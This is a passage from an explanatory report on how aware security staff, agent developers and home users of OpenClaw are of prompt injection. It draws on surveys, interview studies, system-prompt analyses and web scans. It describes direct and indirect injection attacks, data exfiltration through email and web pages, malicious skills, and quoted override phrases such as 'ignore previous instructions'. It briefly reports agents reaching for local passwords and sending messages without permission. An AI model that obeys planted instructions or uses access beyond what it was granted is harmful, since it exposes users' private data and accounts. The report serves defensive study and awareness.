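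None of these versions isolates prompt injection, and many respondents were not security specialists. AllMind's *Cybersecurity risk will accelerate this year, fueled in part by AI* (2026) reports a sample of 804 leaders in 92 countries, of whom 316 were chief information security officers. Asked about generative AI, 34% named data leaks as their leading concern and 29% named attackers' growing capabilities. Those who named data leaks may have had prompt injection in mind, since the theft of Marta's bank statements would be both a data leak and a prompt injection, or they may have been thinking of an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot.

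Surveys by security vendors tend to be broader still. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92% of security professionals were concerned about the impact of AI agents, which could include anything from prompt injection to job losses. Other surveys count incidents. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15% of respondents reported a generative AI security incident in the past year, and prompt injection was among the most common kinds, alongside data leakage and biased output. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, cites a figure of 32% of organisations reporting a prompt injection attack. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because an attack can fail without causing an incident. But both depend on someone noticing, so a low count may reflect either few attacks or little awareness.

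In a VentureBeat survey of 100 decision-makers, 65.3% did not report having dedicated defences against prompt injection. Whether a company has bought defences is even weaker evidence of what its staff know. A hypothetical security chief who understands the mechanism precisely might, for that reason, refuse to let any agent read mail from outside. She would have no incidents to report, see no need to buy a filter and worry more about staff pasting patient records into chatbots. Another might read a headline, become alarmed and buy a product of the kind that David C told readers to be wary of. Judged by worry and purchases, he would seem more aware, although she knows more and her company is safer.

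The World Economic Forum's question about whether organisations assess the security of AI tools before deploying them comes closer to measuring action. The share that do rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% assessed tools periodically and 24% only once, while about a third had no process for doing so. This is progress, but an assessment may involve only checking where the vendor stores its data. The percentages don't show how many assessors ask what an outsider could write into the agent's context window.

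O'Reilly's earlier survey comes closest to measuring knowledge. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tech Professionals Highlight Critical AI Security Skills Gap*, 33.9% of technology professionals in 2024 reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly around new vulnerabilities such as prompt injection. They were judging their organisations, and people who know little about a subject may not notice that their colleagues know little about it either.

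Most security staff have probably heard the term "prompt injection" by now, since it has long topped OWASP's list, but none of these surveys tested that. The only evidence of how well they understand the mechanism is testimony, such as David C's remark that many of the security professionals he talks to misunderstand it. Their worry about permissions suggests that many recognise part of their own exposure, though for reasons other than injection. It is not known how many have restricted an agent because of injection.

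### Interviews with 28 independent developers

Interviews can separate these things better than a list of concerns can, because the interviewer hears what people say before anyone mentions prompt injection. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 independent agent developers in China. They define independent developers as individuals or small teams who start, build and distribute their own products without an employer or client setting the requirements.

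Between May and July, the researchers advertised on the social platforms Rednote and WeChat and asked personal contacts for referrals. They received 80 replies to a screening survey and interviewed all 28 people who met their criteria, of whom 20 came from Rednote, six from WeChat and two through personal contacts. Each participant received 360 yuan, or about $50. The paper appeared in early June 2026, so the recruitment must have taken place in the summer of 2025 or earlier, before OpenClaw came into wide use.

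Eight participants were students, and the others included engineers, teachers, researchers and a news worker. Only one had a background in security or privacy. The participants had built agents for education, healthcare, finance and emotional support, among other uses. Thirteen had written their own software or called a model provider's service directly, while eight had used platforms that require little or no programming, such as Coze and Dify.

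The interviews lasted 40 minutes on average. They began with open questions, such as which privacy or security issues the participant's agent might involve, and the interviewers avoided technical terms until participants had described threats in their own words. Later questions covered how data moved through the agent, where the participant had learned about these topics, and what they did at each stage of development. Near the end, the script includes a direct question about whether the agent might be vulnerable to prompt injection, with a short explanation of the term.

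Only one developer brought up prompt injection on their own, and compared it to attacks on databases. Eight recognised that someone could attack an agent with crafted prompts, for instance to extract the developer's instructions or the documents behind the agent. One of them described a "digital human", an on-screen character that responds to viewers' comments. A viewer typed "developer mode", told the character it was a cat and ordered it to meow 100 times, and it immediately began meowing.

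In all of these examples, the attacker is a user typing to the agent. Zhang and colleagues quote nobody who describes an instruction arriving in a web page, an email or a document. The participants may have known of such attacks, but they described direct injection, which had embarrassed companies with public bots since September 2022. A developer who knows only this form might guard the chat box carefully but connect the agent to a mailbox without guarding against instructions in the emails it reads.

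The participants worried mostly about false answers, copyright, and content unsuitable for children. For example, an agent might explain how to make a bomb to a child who has just read about one. Zhang and colleagues treat this as confusing a model's limitations with security risks. That seems a little harsh, since someone who builds an educational agent for children has good reason to put unsafe answers first. One developer also described an agent that might search a local file for database passwords when it couldn't complete a task by ordinary means. He therefore knew that an agent could use access its owner had not meant it to use, although his example involved no attacker.

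### Is "blind" the right word?

Zhang and colleagues sum up developers as "blind to security vulnerabilities like prompt injection and evasion", where evasion means altering an input so that a model misjudges it. In the abstract they use the milder phrase "low awareness", which fits the counts better.

The count of one measures what came to mind rather than what people knew. At least some of the others recognised a form of the attack when they talked about it. Eight of the 28 participants (29%) did. Even if the sample had been random, that count would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 47%. Zhang and colleagues say they sought depth, not statistical results.

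Eleven participants were unaware of certain risks even when the interviewer brought them up, but this count supports "blind" less than it might seem to. The risks that Zhang and colleagues name there are evasion and model reverse engineering, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. A person can understand prompt injection well without knowing either term. The answers to the direct question about prompt injection would settle the matter, but the paper gives no tally of them. A tally would still need careful reading, because the question explained the attack, and many people will agree that their product "might" be vulnerable to something an expert has just described.

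Counting only what people raise without help still has some merit, because nobody prompts a developer who is deciding at home whether to let an agent read a mailbox. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Danilova and colleagues (2021) in which freelance programmers failed to identify ordinary vulnerabilities unless the client explicitly prompted them. Knowledge that developers recall only when asked may make the finished agent little safer than ignorance would. By that reasoning, one in 28 is the more informative figure, although "blind" remains the wrong word for people who could describe the attack when they thought about it.

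The sample has biases in both directions. Developers who volunteer to talk about security for 40 minutes are probably more interested in it than most, so awareness among developers overall is probably lower than in the sample. But some participants' agents may have faced little risk from injection. A companion that only chats with one user and has no tools for sending data lacks most of the lethal trifecta, so its developer has less reason to raise the subject. The paper does not sort participants by what their agents could read and do, so it can't separate developers who overlooked a serious risk from those whose agents faced little risk.

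### Who they think is responsible, and what they do

Most participants accepted some responsibility for security, but nine put the work off until the product had grown or a concrete threat appeared. Ten thought others, usually the platform or the model's provider, shared the responsibility or should take it on. One said that if something runs on a provider's platform or cloud, "that's their problems and responsibilities". Another thought companies like OpenAI had more responsibility because they were bigger.

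For prompt injection, this belief is half right. Only the provider can train the model to resist attacks, and an independent developer can't fix a model that follows a stranger's instructions 1% of the time. But the developer decides whether the agent can read a customer's messages and issue refunds, and that determines how much harm a successful attack will do. Six participants said they had left out security controls on their own servers because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default. That may often be a reasonable assumption for storage and encryption, but a provider's good reputation doesn't make it safe to connect a language model to everything.

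The most useful protection in the study seems to have been a side effect of trying to make agents more reliable. Ten developers had replaced some of their agent's freedom with a fixed workflow, in which the program decides the order of steps and the model only fills them in. They did this to stop unreliable behaviour, mainly the consequences of false answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a similar design against injection, because it gives text from outside fewer opportunities to trigger an action. How much it helps depends on the details, since a fixed workflow that always ends by emailing a summary can still leak data in the summary.

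These developers acted, which is the fourth level of awareness, perhaps without having reached the second. Their protection is therefore fragile. If a newer model makes fewer mistakes, the fixed workflow will look like an unnecessary restriction, and a developer who never saw it as a defense against hostile text may remove it.

### Where developers learn about security

Twenty-one of the 28 developers rarely looked at formal documentation before they adopted an outside service. One explained that "whether or not I see the document, I still need to use the service." These were documents such as privacy policies, which are long and which developers can't change, so the result doesn't show that written warnings are useless. Developers might still read a short page on how to connect a mailbox safely, especially if they needed it to make the connection work.

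Participants did learn from other sources. They followed the news, searched Rednote and the video site Bilibili for solutions to practical problems, and asked friends, colleagues and AI chatbots. One occasionally read security papers. Five applied what they had learned while working in companies. One remark was about company training on how to counter prompt injections, but it is unclear whose experience it was, because the paper attributes it to participant 30 and its list of participants ends at 28.

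Many developers relied on what their users told them. One asked users whether they thought models leaked their private data and what protection they wanted. Another, who was building an agent for children, interviewed parents before starting. Sixteen saw themselves as peers of their users or as developers motivated by passion. Zhang and colleagues argue that this closeness shaped their whole view of risk.

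Developers who listen closely to users will hear a lot about rude answers, intrusive cameras and confusing consent forms, but almost nothing about indirect injection, because the victim sees a normal result and has nothing to report. This may explain the pattern in the interviews better than carelessness does, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

Nine participants also cited a lack of time and money. Eleven said their products received little or no legal or regulatory review, largely because they shared the products in chat groups and outside the main app stores. An independent developer can therefore build an agent and release it to users without meeting anyone whose job is to ask about hostile text.

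### Developers inside companies

A company developer is more likely to meet such a person. Zhang and colleagues contrast their participants with the European AI developers whom Klymenko and colleagues studied in *"We Are Not Future-Ready"* (2025). They report that the Europeans often worried about the misuse of data and knew of advanced risks, but struggled to put protections into practice. This would mean the Europeans knew more about the risks than the independent developers did.

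The comparison is limited because Klymenko and colleagues studied privacy risks. A developer can know which personal data a model might memorise without having considered that instructions in a customer's email could make an agent use the company's refund tool. The two groups also worked under different laws. European developers have the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and one of the Chinese participants envied the clarity of its rules. The GDPR gives companies strong reasons to teach their staff about personal data, but the reasons it gives them to teach about prompt injection are less obvious.

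Zhang and colleagues cite four studies of machine-learning practitioners from 2020 to 2023, by Kumar, Boenisch, Bieringer and Mink and their respective colleagues. In Zhang's account, practitioners had little general awareness of security, confused attacks on machine learning with traditional threats, and lacked the motivation and education to deal with them. Some left the matter to "the IT guys". The studies mostly covered older attacks, such as altered images that fool a classifier, and three of the four came out before Willison's post of September 2022 made the term "prompt injection" widely known. They can't be used to place anyone on the four levels, but they show that people who built AI systems were neglecting security before language models became products.

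Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier studies inconsistently. In their review of earlier work, they say the practitioners have low awareness and confused ideas. In their discussion, they cite the same four studies, along with Klymenko and colleagues, as evidence of "broad threat awareness" that independent developers lack. Both descriptions could be true of different people or different threats, but they don't explain which. No one has yet asked both groups the same questions, so the claim that independent developers know less about prompt injection than company developers is plausible but unproven.

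There is better evidence that company developers tend to leave responsibility for security to a colleague, whereas independent developers leave it to a platform. A colleague can at least look at the agent and object, but the platform's operator usually doesn't know what the developer has built.

### What developers write in their prompts

People may describe their habits more favourably in an interview than their work justifies. Researchers can check these accounts against the instructions people write for their agents, because a developer who has thought about hostile text may well have told the model how to treat it.

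Developers ordinarily start by assuming that all the text in a prompt is harmless. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its subject with an imaginary developer, Peter, who is building a chatbot for travel bookings. He writes its instructions, loads a customer's details from a database and joins the two into one piece of text. Willison identified this construction as the cause of prompt injection in 2022. If customers can edit a field in their own record, they can write into Peter's instructions. The paper also describes how developers build such software by trial and error, changing the prompt until the model does what they want. Peter could repeat this fifty times without seeing an injection, because none of his test customers is trying to trick him.

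*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) covers the largest collection of system prompts from finished products, with 407 prompts from 62 vendors. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it. Anthropic published 31 of the prompts itself, and the rest were leaks or reconstructions. A simple program sorted each paragraph by its main function, based on the words it contained. About 58% of the words concerned tools and how to use them, 5.4% concerned safety policy, and 0.2% explicitly addressed the boundary between instructions and untrusted text. Based on the average lengths given in the paper, the collection has roughly 1.7 million words, so 0.2% is about eight words per prompt.

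That figure is probably too low. The program assigned each paragraph to a single function, so a sentence about hostile web pages in a long paragraph on browsing would count as tool instructions. Word counts are also a poor measure of importance, since one sentence can state a whole policy. The count by vendor is more informative. In a subset that covers all 62 vendors, 35 used at least one of five techniques that Patsakis and colleagues class as defences against injection, and 27 used none. Most of the 35 relied only on telling the model not to reveal its instructions. To the extent that this works, it protects the vendor's text from curious users, but it does not protect a user whose agent reads a hostile email.

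Thirteen vendors combined two or more techniques. Two others, Notion and Vercel, used only one, but it concerned the authority of text. Notion ranked sources by precedence, and Vercel marked some text as data only. At most about 15 of the 62 vendors, or a quarter, therefore had anything in these prompts beyond secrecy. Seven of the 15, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, combined three or more techniques, and all seven told the model to ignore instructions embedded in other material.

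The most detailed text on prompt injection appears in the prompts of the most exposed products, Anthropic's extension for Chrome and Perplexity's browser assistant, which must read whatever pages their users visit. Both prompts treat web pages and emails as untrusted, rank them below the user's instructions and list typical patterns of attack. One looks like a close paraphrase of the other, though Patsakis and colleagues could not tell whether either company had drawn on the other's text. Whoever wrote these prompts clearly understood how prompt injection works and recognised that their own product was exposed to it.

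The absence of such language from the other prompts is harder to interpret. Some of these prompts belong to small assistants that may never read text from strangers, and a leaked prompt may be incomplete. A vendor may also have put its defence outside the prompt, for instance in a program that blocks certain tool calls. That is the better place for it, because the model may not follow a rule in the prompt, as the players of HackAPrompt showed. Developers could therefore leave out such a rule whether they know a lot about prompt injection or very little. Even so, it seems unlikely that most of the 47 vendors without such language had built something stronger.

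Coding agents can be studied more closely because four of the most popular ones are open source and their developers record the reasons for changes. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, ran 1,886 releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code in isolation and captured the first request each release sent to its model. Text on permissions and on operations that are hard to reverse made up 2% to 6% of the instructions in a typical release. For the four open-source agents, they also traced changes in these requests to the developers' explanations and found 444 sets of changes with a stated reason.

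Only 13 of the 444 (3%) cited safety and security, a category that includes protection against prompt injection and destructive actions, while 150 cited the model's behaviour. Even among 24 sets of changes to the text on permissions and risky operations, two cited safety and 13 cited behaviour. The low counts for safety may partly reflect how developers word their reasons. A developer who writes "stop the agent from editing files when the user only asked a question" has made the agent safer, but the change will be counted under behaviour.

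Paixão and colleagues also cite earlier work in which only 21.9% of the code changes that altered a prompt mentioned doing so, and maintainers sometimes describe a security fix vaguely to avoid helping attackers. The first request doesn't include any warning that an agent adds later, when it passes a web page to the model. The makers of these agents certainly know about prompt injection, but the 3% suggests that it is seldom the reason for their everyday revisions of the instructions.

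People who deploy coding agents also write instructions for them, in files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads whenever it works on a project. These files are better evidence of what deployers know than a vendor's prompt is. According to Paixão and colleagues, research on them has found limited attention to security. But a security rule in such a file can be unrelated to prompt injection, such as a rule about storing passwords safely in the finished program. A developer who understands how weak written rules are might also cut off the agent's internet access instead of adding a rule, so the permissions that developers grant would be better evidence.

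## How much do non-specialists who set up their own agents know?

Researchers can examine the prompts and configuration files that developers leave behind, but people who install an agent at home usually leave no such record unless they write about it publicly. Users of OpenClaw have written about it a great deal. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. By August 2026 it had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is only a bookmark, so it is unclear how many people run OpenClaw.

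Two research teams have analysed what these users write on Reddit. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, looked for reports of security problems. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, looked for what people care about when they hand work to an agent. Neither team questioned users directly, so the results show what users chose to write about but are only weak evidence of what they knew.

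### Decisions at installation

A person who installs OpenClaw has to decide which accounts to connect, which files the agent can reach, who can contact it over the network and which skills to add.

Each connected account gives the agent more to read and more ways to send messages. One user in Akhond's collection connected OpenClaw to the chat services Discord and Telegram, then found it was sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The quoted post doesn't show whether the cause was a stranger's text, a mistake or a misunderstood setting. Another user, quoted by Ma and colleagues, runs one assistant for their whole immediate family. OpenClaw uses a single shared session by default, so unless that user has changed the setting, one relative's messages could appear in an answer to another.

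If OpenClaw runs on someone's everyday computer, it may be able to read their tax records and saved passwords. Some users avoid this by giving the agent a separate machine, and one put it on a rented server specifically to keep it away from their files. The agent also needs passwords and keys for the services it uses, and one user complained that OpenClaw stores these in ordinary text files. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) lists private files, credentials, chats and payment details among the things an injection could expose.

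Network exposure depends on the gateway, the interface through which the owner controls the agent. If the gateway accepts connections from anywhere and has no password, anyone who finds it can give the agent orders. One Reddit user warned of more than 900 exposed gateways that were leaking keys and chats, and *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide, also lists exposed interfaces as a common fault at first set-up. An intruder who gets in this way doesn't need prompt injection. This is also a more familiar kind of security problem, because the owner can fix it completely by closing the gateway to outsiders.

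A skill contains directions for doing a task, partly written in plain language that the agent's model follows. Installing one therefore lets a stranger give the agent instructions and often supply code as well. One user described an installation that had quietly collected cloud credentials and access keys, and stressed that "real devs" had fallen for it.

Marta could make all of these decisions without ever hearing of prompt injection. She would probably see them as questions of convenience: which app she likes to chat in, whether she has a spare computer, whether she can reach the assistant from her phone, and which add-ons look useful.

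### Reports of security problems

Akhond and colleagues collected more than 25,000 posts written between January and July 2026 on 13 Reddit forums devoted to OpenClaw or closely related to it. They used two language models to screen every post and kept the 1,218 that both flagged as possibly relevant to security. People then read these and found 162 that described a concrete security concern with OpenClaw, about 0.6% of the collection.

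The researchers added 180 problem reports from OpenClaw's GitHub page, where the writers are more likely to be programmers. They used a standard catalogue of software weaknesses to label each kind of weakness evident in a post or report. This produced 521 labels, 329 of them from Reddit. The largest group, with 184 labels, concerned access problems, such as missing passwords or an agent with broader permissions than its owner intended. Another 96 concerned exposed data, and 87 concerned injection.

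Those 87 include more than prompt injection. The most common type is improper input validation, an old and general fault in which a program fails to check what it receives. Akhond and colleagues note that the Reddit posts in this group were mostly about risks like prompt injection, while the GitHub reports more often described ordinary validation flaws. But their category counts combine both sources, so the number of users who raised prompt injection is unknown. The 184 access weaknesses don't represent 184 people either, because a single post could receive several labels. In one post, a user complained of an open gateway, a disabled sandbox (a barrier between the agent and the rest of the computer), passwords in plain text and a lack of logs.

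At least one of the posters understood indirect prompt injection well, warning that a malicious email, web page or document could make the agent leak data or run commands. Other posters had noticed that something was wrong with their set-up but didn't mention hostile text.

### Why 0.6% does not measure ignorance

The 0.6% is a share of posts, so it doesn't show that more than 99% of OpenClaw users are unaware of the danger. Most posts on a forum about a new program are about getting it to work, and someone who asks why WhatsApp won't connect may understand prompt injection well. A person who has locked down their agent may also have nothing to ask, and so never post about security.

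The share is uncertain too. To check for missed posts, Akhond and colleagues read 200 random posts that both models had rejected and found none about security, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, the roughly 24,000 posts they discarded would include about 350 more about security, which would raise the share from 0.6% to about 2%. They call their counts lower-bound estimates for this reason.

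Ma and colleagues used a broader category and found a much larger share. Judging from the percentages they give, about 7,200 of the 73,093 posts they analysed, or 10%, were mainly about what the agent could reach and who controlled that access. This category covers privacy and data ownership as well as security, and it includes posts that do not report a concrete weakness. The two collections also differ, since Ma's includes comments and keeps only first-person accounts, but the gap between 0.6% and 10% still shows how much the result depends on what researchers count.

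A post about security does not prove that its author understands prompt injection. The warning about 900 exposed gateways, for example, concerns a different problem, and a user could repeat it from a headline without knowing what a gateway does.

People who post also differ from people who don't. Ma and colleagues describe their posters as early adopters, who may write mainly when an experience seems worth telling. Someone who spends evenings in an OpenClaw forum has probably seen more warnings than someone who followed a setup video once and never looked at the settings again, which would make posters better informed than the average user. But forums also attract people whose installation has gone wrong, while experienced users can solve their own problems and stay silent. The first effect is probably larger, though neither study can test this. Both studies also count posts rather than people,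 so a few worried users who post often could account for much of the security discussion.

### The advice users give each other

The 162 security posts attracted 1,787 comments. A language model picked out 462 that might contain advice. Akhond and colleagues read those and kept 315 that recommended something specific. They sorted the 543 suggestions in these comments into seven groups.

| Advice | Share of the 543 suggestions |
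|---|---|
| Limit what the agent may access (least privilege) | 27% |
| Isolate it from the rest of the computer | 17% |
| Monitor and record what it does | 14% |
| Distrust skills and plugins from strangers | 12% |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% |
| Require a person's approval | 10% |
| Restrict network access | 10% |

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. One commenter suggested a separate GitHub key that only let the agent propose code changes, which someone else would have to accept. The equivalent for Marta would be an assistant that can write drafts but not send them.

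Isolation is more likely to give people false confidence, because it protects the computer but not the accounts connected to the agent. "Never run this on bare metal", wrote one user, who recommended a container, a closed-off environment in which a program can't see the rest of the computer. If Marta used one, a hostile email could no longer get at the bank statements on her disk. But the assistant would still need access to her mailbox to read her mail, so the email could make it forward her contracts and the letters from the clinic.

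Most of the seven groups limit the private data an agent can reach or the actions it can take. Only one, distrust of skills, is mainly about keeping strangers' text away from the agent. That may be because people want an agent so that it can read their mail and browse the web for them, and advice to give that up would be unpopular.

The forum's advice on protecting an agent is therefore fairly sound as a whole, but it's much less clear how many members know it. Akhond and colleagues call the people who gave the advice "practitioners", and some may be professional engineers. Nobody has checked how many readers followed it, and newcomers who never open these threads won't see it. Akhond and colleagues conclude that users are making up for missing safeguards and that these should be built in.

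### Risk as access

Ma and colleagues searched Reddit for OpenClaw and its two earlier names, which gave them a much larger collection of about 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026. A language model kept those that described the writer's own experience. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then chose one excerpt from each and recorded the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the writer saw the value as upheld, and any consequence for the writer. The final set had 73,093 posts and comments, of which 44,767 mentioned a consequence.

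Six people working in pairs checked the model's labels on 400 posts. Each pair agreed on 82% to 99% of posts, depending on the label. They could see the model's answer before giving their own, which probably raised agreement. The model was also less reliable on rare categories. Because each post received only one main value, a long complaint about cost that briefly mentioned prompt injection would count as a post about cost.

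Users wrote most often about what the agent could do for them, whether it worked dependably and how much it cost. Ma and colleagues found that users who wrote about risk described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. One was afraid to connect the agent to their company's data and tools. Another discovered that other people using the same computer could read OpenClaw's settings and access keys.

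The evidence for this finding is thin. One researcher read a random sample of 20 of the 719 posts that combined a concern about access with exposure to some risk, then discussed the themes with colleagues. Even if none of the 20 had mentioned actual harm, up to about 14% of the 719, or 100 posts, could still have done so. The larger counts are consistent with the finding, however, as only about a third of posts on access mentioned any consequence for the writer, compared with more than three quarters of posts on dependability.

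Attacks can happen without anyone reporting harm, so judging risk by what an agent can access is a sensible habit, similar to the one David C recommends to professionals. A user who is afraid to connect company data has recognised their own exposure, which is the third of the four levels of awareness. But they may be worried about mistakes or a vendor looking at their data, and may not know that an email could contain instructions for the agent.

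A few users did know about prompt injection. One had run OpenClaw for several months and was "increasingly worried about prompt injection". They had tried filtering content, found that it didn't work, and asked whether anyone else was thinking about the problem. They had reached the third level and were stuck on the fourth, and their question suggests they thought few others had got that far.

Some users in Ma and colleagues' study kept extending their agent's reach after installing it, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for their agent. This suggests the paper is only partly right that users settled the agent's reach at installation. Posts about what the agent could do for its owner were the most contented in the study, with the value upheld in 77% of them. People who are happy with an agent have good reason to give it more to do, so someone who thought carefully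 about permissions in February could have an agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta by April.

Users also viewed the same safeguard, human approval, in very different ways. One had set a rule for an agent that wrote to strangers on their behalf, "nothing sends without a human", which would have protected Marta's bank statements. Another asked how to stop their computer from requesting permission for things they had told the agent to do, and thought the repeated requests meant they had set it up wrongly. They may well have been right, since asking twice about the same step is useless. But prompt injection is a reason to keep at least some of those requests, and users who don't know about it will see them only as interruptions.

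### Agents that office staff build

Many people now set up agents at work without installing anything, because project trackers, customer databases and automation services let employees build them in software the company already uses. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* reports figures from Nudge Security, which monitors its customers' use of AI tools. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven and about 44% had more than ten. These agents ran on 15 platforms.

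Some platforms give each agent its own account, but agents often use the credentials of the employee who built them or a connection that a whole team shares. Typically the employee has clicked "allow" on a request to let an AI tool read their email, files or messages, and that permission lasts until somebody revokes it. The company's logs then show the employee's name, so a security officer can't easily tell which actions were the agent's.

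A sales manager might build an agent to summarise customers' messages and update their records. The agent can access everything the manager can, and it reads text written by customers. If it can also send replies, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, although the manager has seen no warning beyond a permission screen. It also breaks the rule that David C passed on, because customers' text reaches a model with a manager's access.

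These figures come from a vendor's data on its own customers. Companies that pay to monitor AI tools may have more agents than most, or keep them under better control, and Nudge Security benefits if the problem looks serious. Help Net Security reports only that credentials are "often" borrowed and gives no percentage. The main limitation is that the data show what agents are connected to, not what their builders understand. The sales manager may know the risk and have limited the agent to internal notes. But building such an agent takes no more technical knowledge than filling in a form, so most of the people who do it probably haven't studied the OWASP list first.

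### What surveys have asked the public

A brief search found no representative survey of how many ordinary users know about prompt injection, though one may exist. Without such a survey, nobody can responsibly say what percentage of people who set up their own agents know about it, and the claim that most don't is only a plausible guess.

General surveys don't show how much these people know about prompt injection. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of US adults were highly aware of AI, up from 26% in 2022. It asked how much they had heard or read about AI, so someone who follows the news about chatbots and jobs would count as highly aware. Even *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment on how people perceive attacks through AI agents, asked participants beforehand whether they had heard of problems such as incorrect outputs or unexpected behaviour, which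 could describe almost any failure.

The closest thing to a population survey measures behaviour. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. The sample closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least weekly, and 1,043 of these regular users completed the full questionnaire. The researchers kept the 906 who passed quality checks.

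Respondents reported whether they gave the chatbot material they had not created themselves, and whether they had connected it to other programs, such as a calendar or email. Of those who used chatbots at work, 39% shared outside material, about 24% had connected a program, and 12% had done both, which leaves them open to indirect injection. Among those who used chatbots for leisure, the figures were about 35%, 16% and 8%.

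72 people had this combination at work and 63 in their leisure time. Grosse and Ebert don't say how many people are in both groups, so the total is between 72 and 135, or 8% to 15% of regular users. If the regular users surveyed were typical of all weekly users, roughly 3% to 5% of UK adults had this combination in mid-2024. Respondents may not have used both features in the same conversation, and most chatbots at the time could do far less unsupervised than OpenClaw can. The share could easily be higher now.

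The questionnaire tested one piece of knowledge, whether the vendor could use people's conversations to improve its models, and 54% said they didn't know. It didn't cover prompt injection, which is much less widely discussed, so it seems unlikely that more people would have known about it. More than a quarter of the users had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, which gave them some experience of manipulating a model. But because they were the ones doing the manipulating, that experience could easily reinforce the belief that the user is always the attacker.

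Grosse and Ebert also found that neither people's ratings of their own technical skill nor their concern about security predicted whether they would connect a chatbot to other programs. At work, the only significant predictor was whether the employer allowed chatbots. Employees may reasonably take that permission as a sign that somebody has checked the risks, but an employer can approve a chatbot without considering what happens when it opens a stranger's document.

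## Why does using an agent not teach people the risk?

Someone who runs an agent every day for six months learns a good deal about what it does well and badly, but most people probably learn very little about prompt injection this way. There are two likely reasons. Hostile text may be so rare that their agents hardly ever read any, or agents may read it and obey it without their owners noticing. Several teams have scanned the web to measure how much of this text exists, and one team ran an experiment on whether people notice when an agent obeys it.

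### How rare is planted text?

The most detailed count is by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", in the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses. These made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The same phrases appear in tutorials and news stories about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches, partly by hand, and removed more than half. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases, which list servers connected to the internet, raised the total to 15,387 injections.

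At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one of these pages roughly every three and a half years. But agents don't open pages at random. The 10,000 most popular sites had fewer injections than average, so an agent that mostly reads well-known sites would encounter them less often. Job listings and shopping sites, including some popular ones, had more than average.

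The true number of injections is certainly higher than the count by Khodayari and colleagues, which they call a lower bound. Their search for known English phrases misses injections that use other languages, unusual wording or text inside images, as well as sites that show their instructions only to AI agents. *Fooling AI Agents*, a report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised injections that such a search can miss, but doesn't estimate how common they are.

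For Marta, the biggest gap is that a web archive doesn't include private email. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the emails that fooled assistants most often quoted a permission the user had supposedly given, and a search for stock phrases would probably miss those emails even if the archive included them. Rates of planted text can also differ enormously between kinds of material. Research cited by Loukides suggests that roughly one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text meant for an AI. If so, a recruiter's agent encounters planted text more than a thousand times as often, per document, as an agent opening random web pages.

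### Pranks, defences and attacks

Most of the planted text on the web would do Marta little harm even if her assistant obeyed it. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the 15,387 injections by purpose. Some had more than one purpose, so the counts for each purpose add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or spoil the AI's output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
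| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The most common injection, with 3,504 copies, instructs the model to return some random numbers. Much of this text seems to be written by people who don't want AI companies to copy their pages. In Common Crawl, 81% of the injections came from the site's own operator and fewer than 2% from visitors' comments. An assistant that followed one of these injections would usually produce a useless summary.

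The 13 attempts to steal data appeared on ten pages. Nine asked for the agent's system prompt and four for secrets. Even if all ten pages were in Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million. Another 157 injections contained commands, such as deleting a database, that could do serious damage if an agent with the right permissions ran them.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did worst, following it 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was invisible to human readers. Closed commercial models followed it in 5 of 800 runs and pointed it out in about a quarter of their runs. Such a message is one of the few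 ways ordinary use could teach somebody about the problem. In six runs, however, a model identified the injection and still followed it.

The models in this test summarized pages and had no tools, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would send a file or make a payment. About one run in eight ended in an error, usually because the page was too long, and those runs aren't evidence that a model resisted an injection.

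Google published its own scans of Common Crawl in April 2026 and found a similar mixture. Some websites contained instructions for AI readers to change their tone of voice, others had instructions to recommend a business, and one was designed to trap AI readers on a page that never finished loading. The few attempts at stealing data were crude, and the example Google shows was a website author's experiment. Some pages included instructions for agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed.

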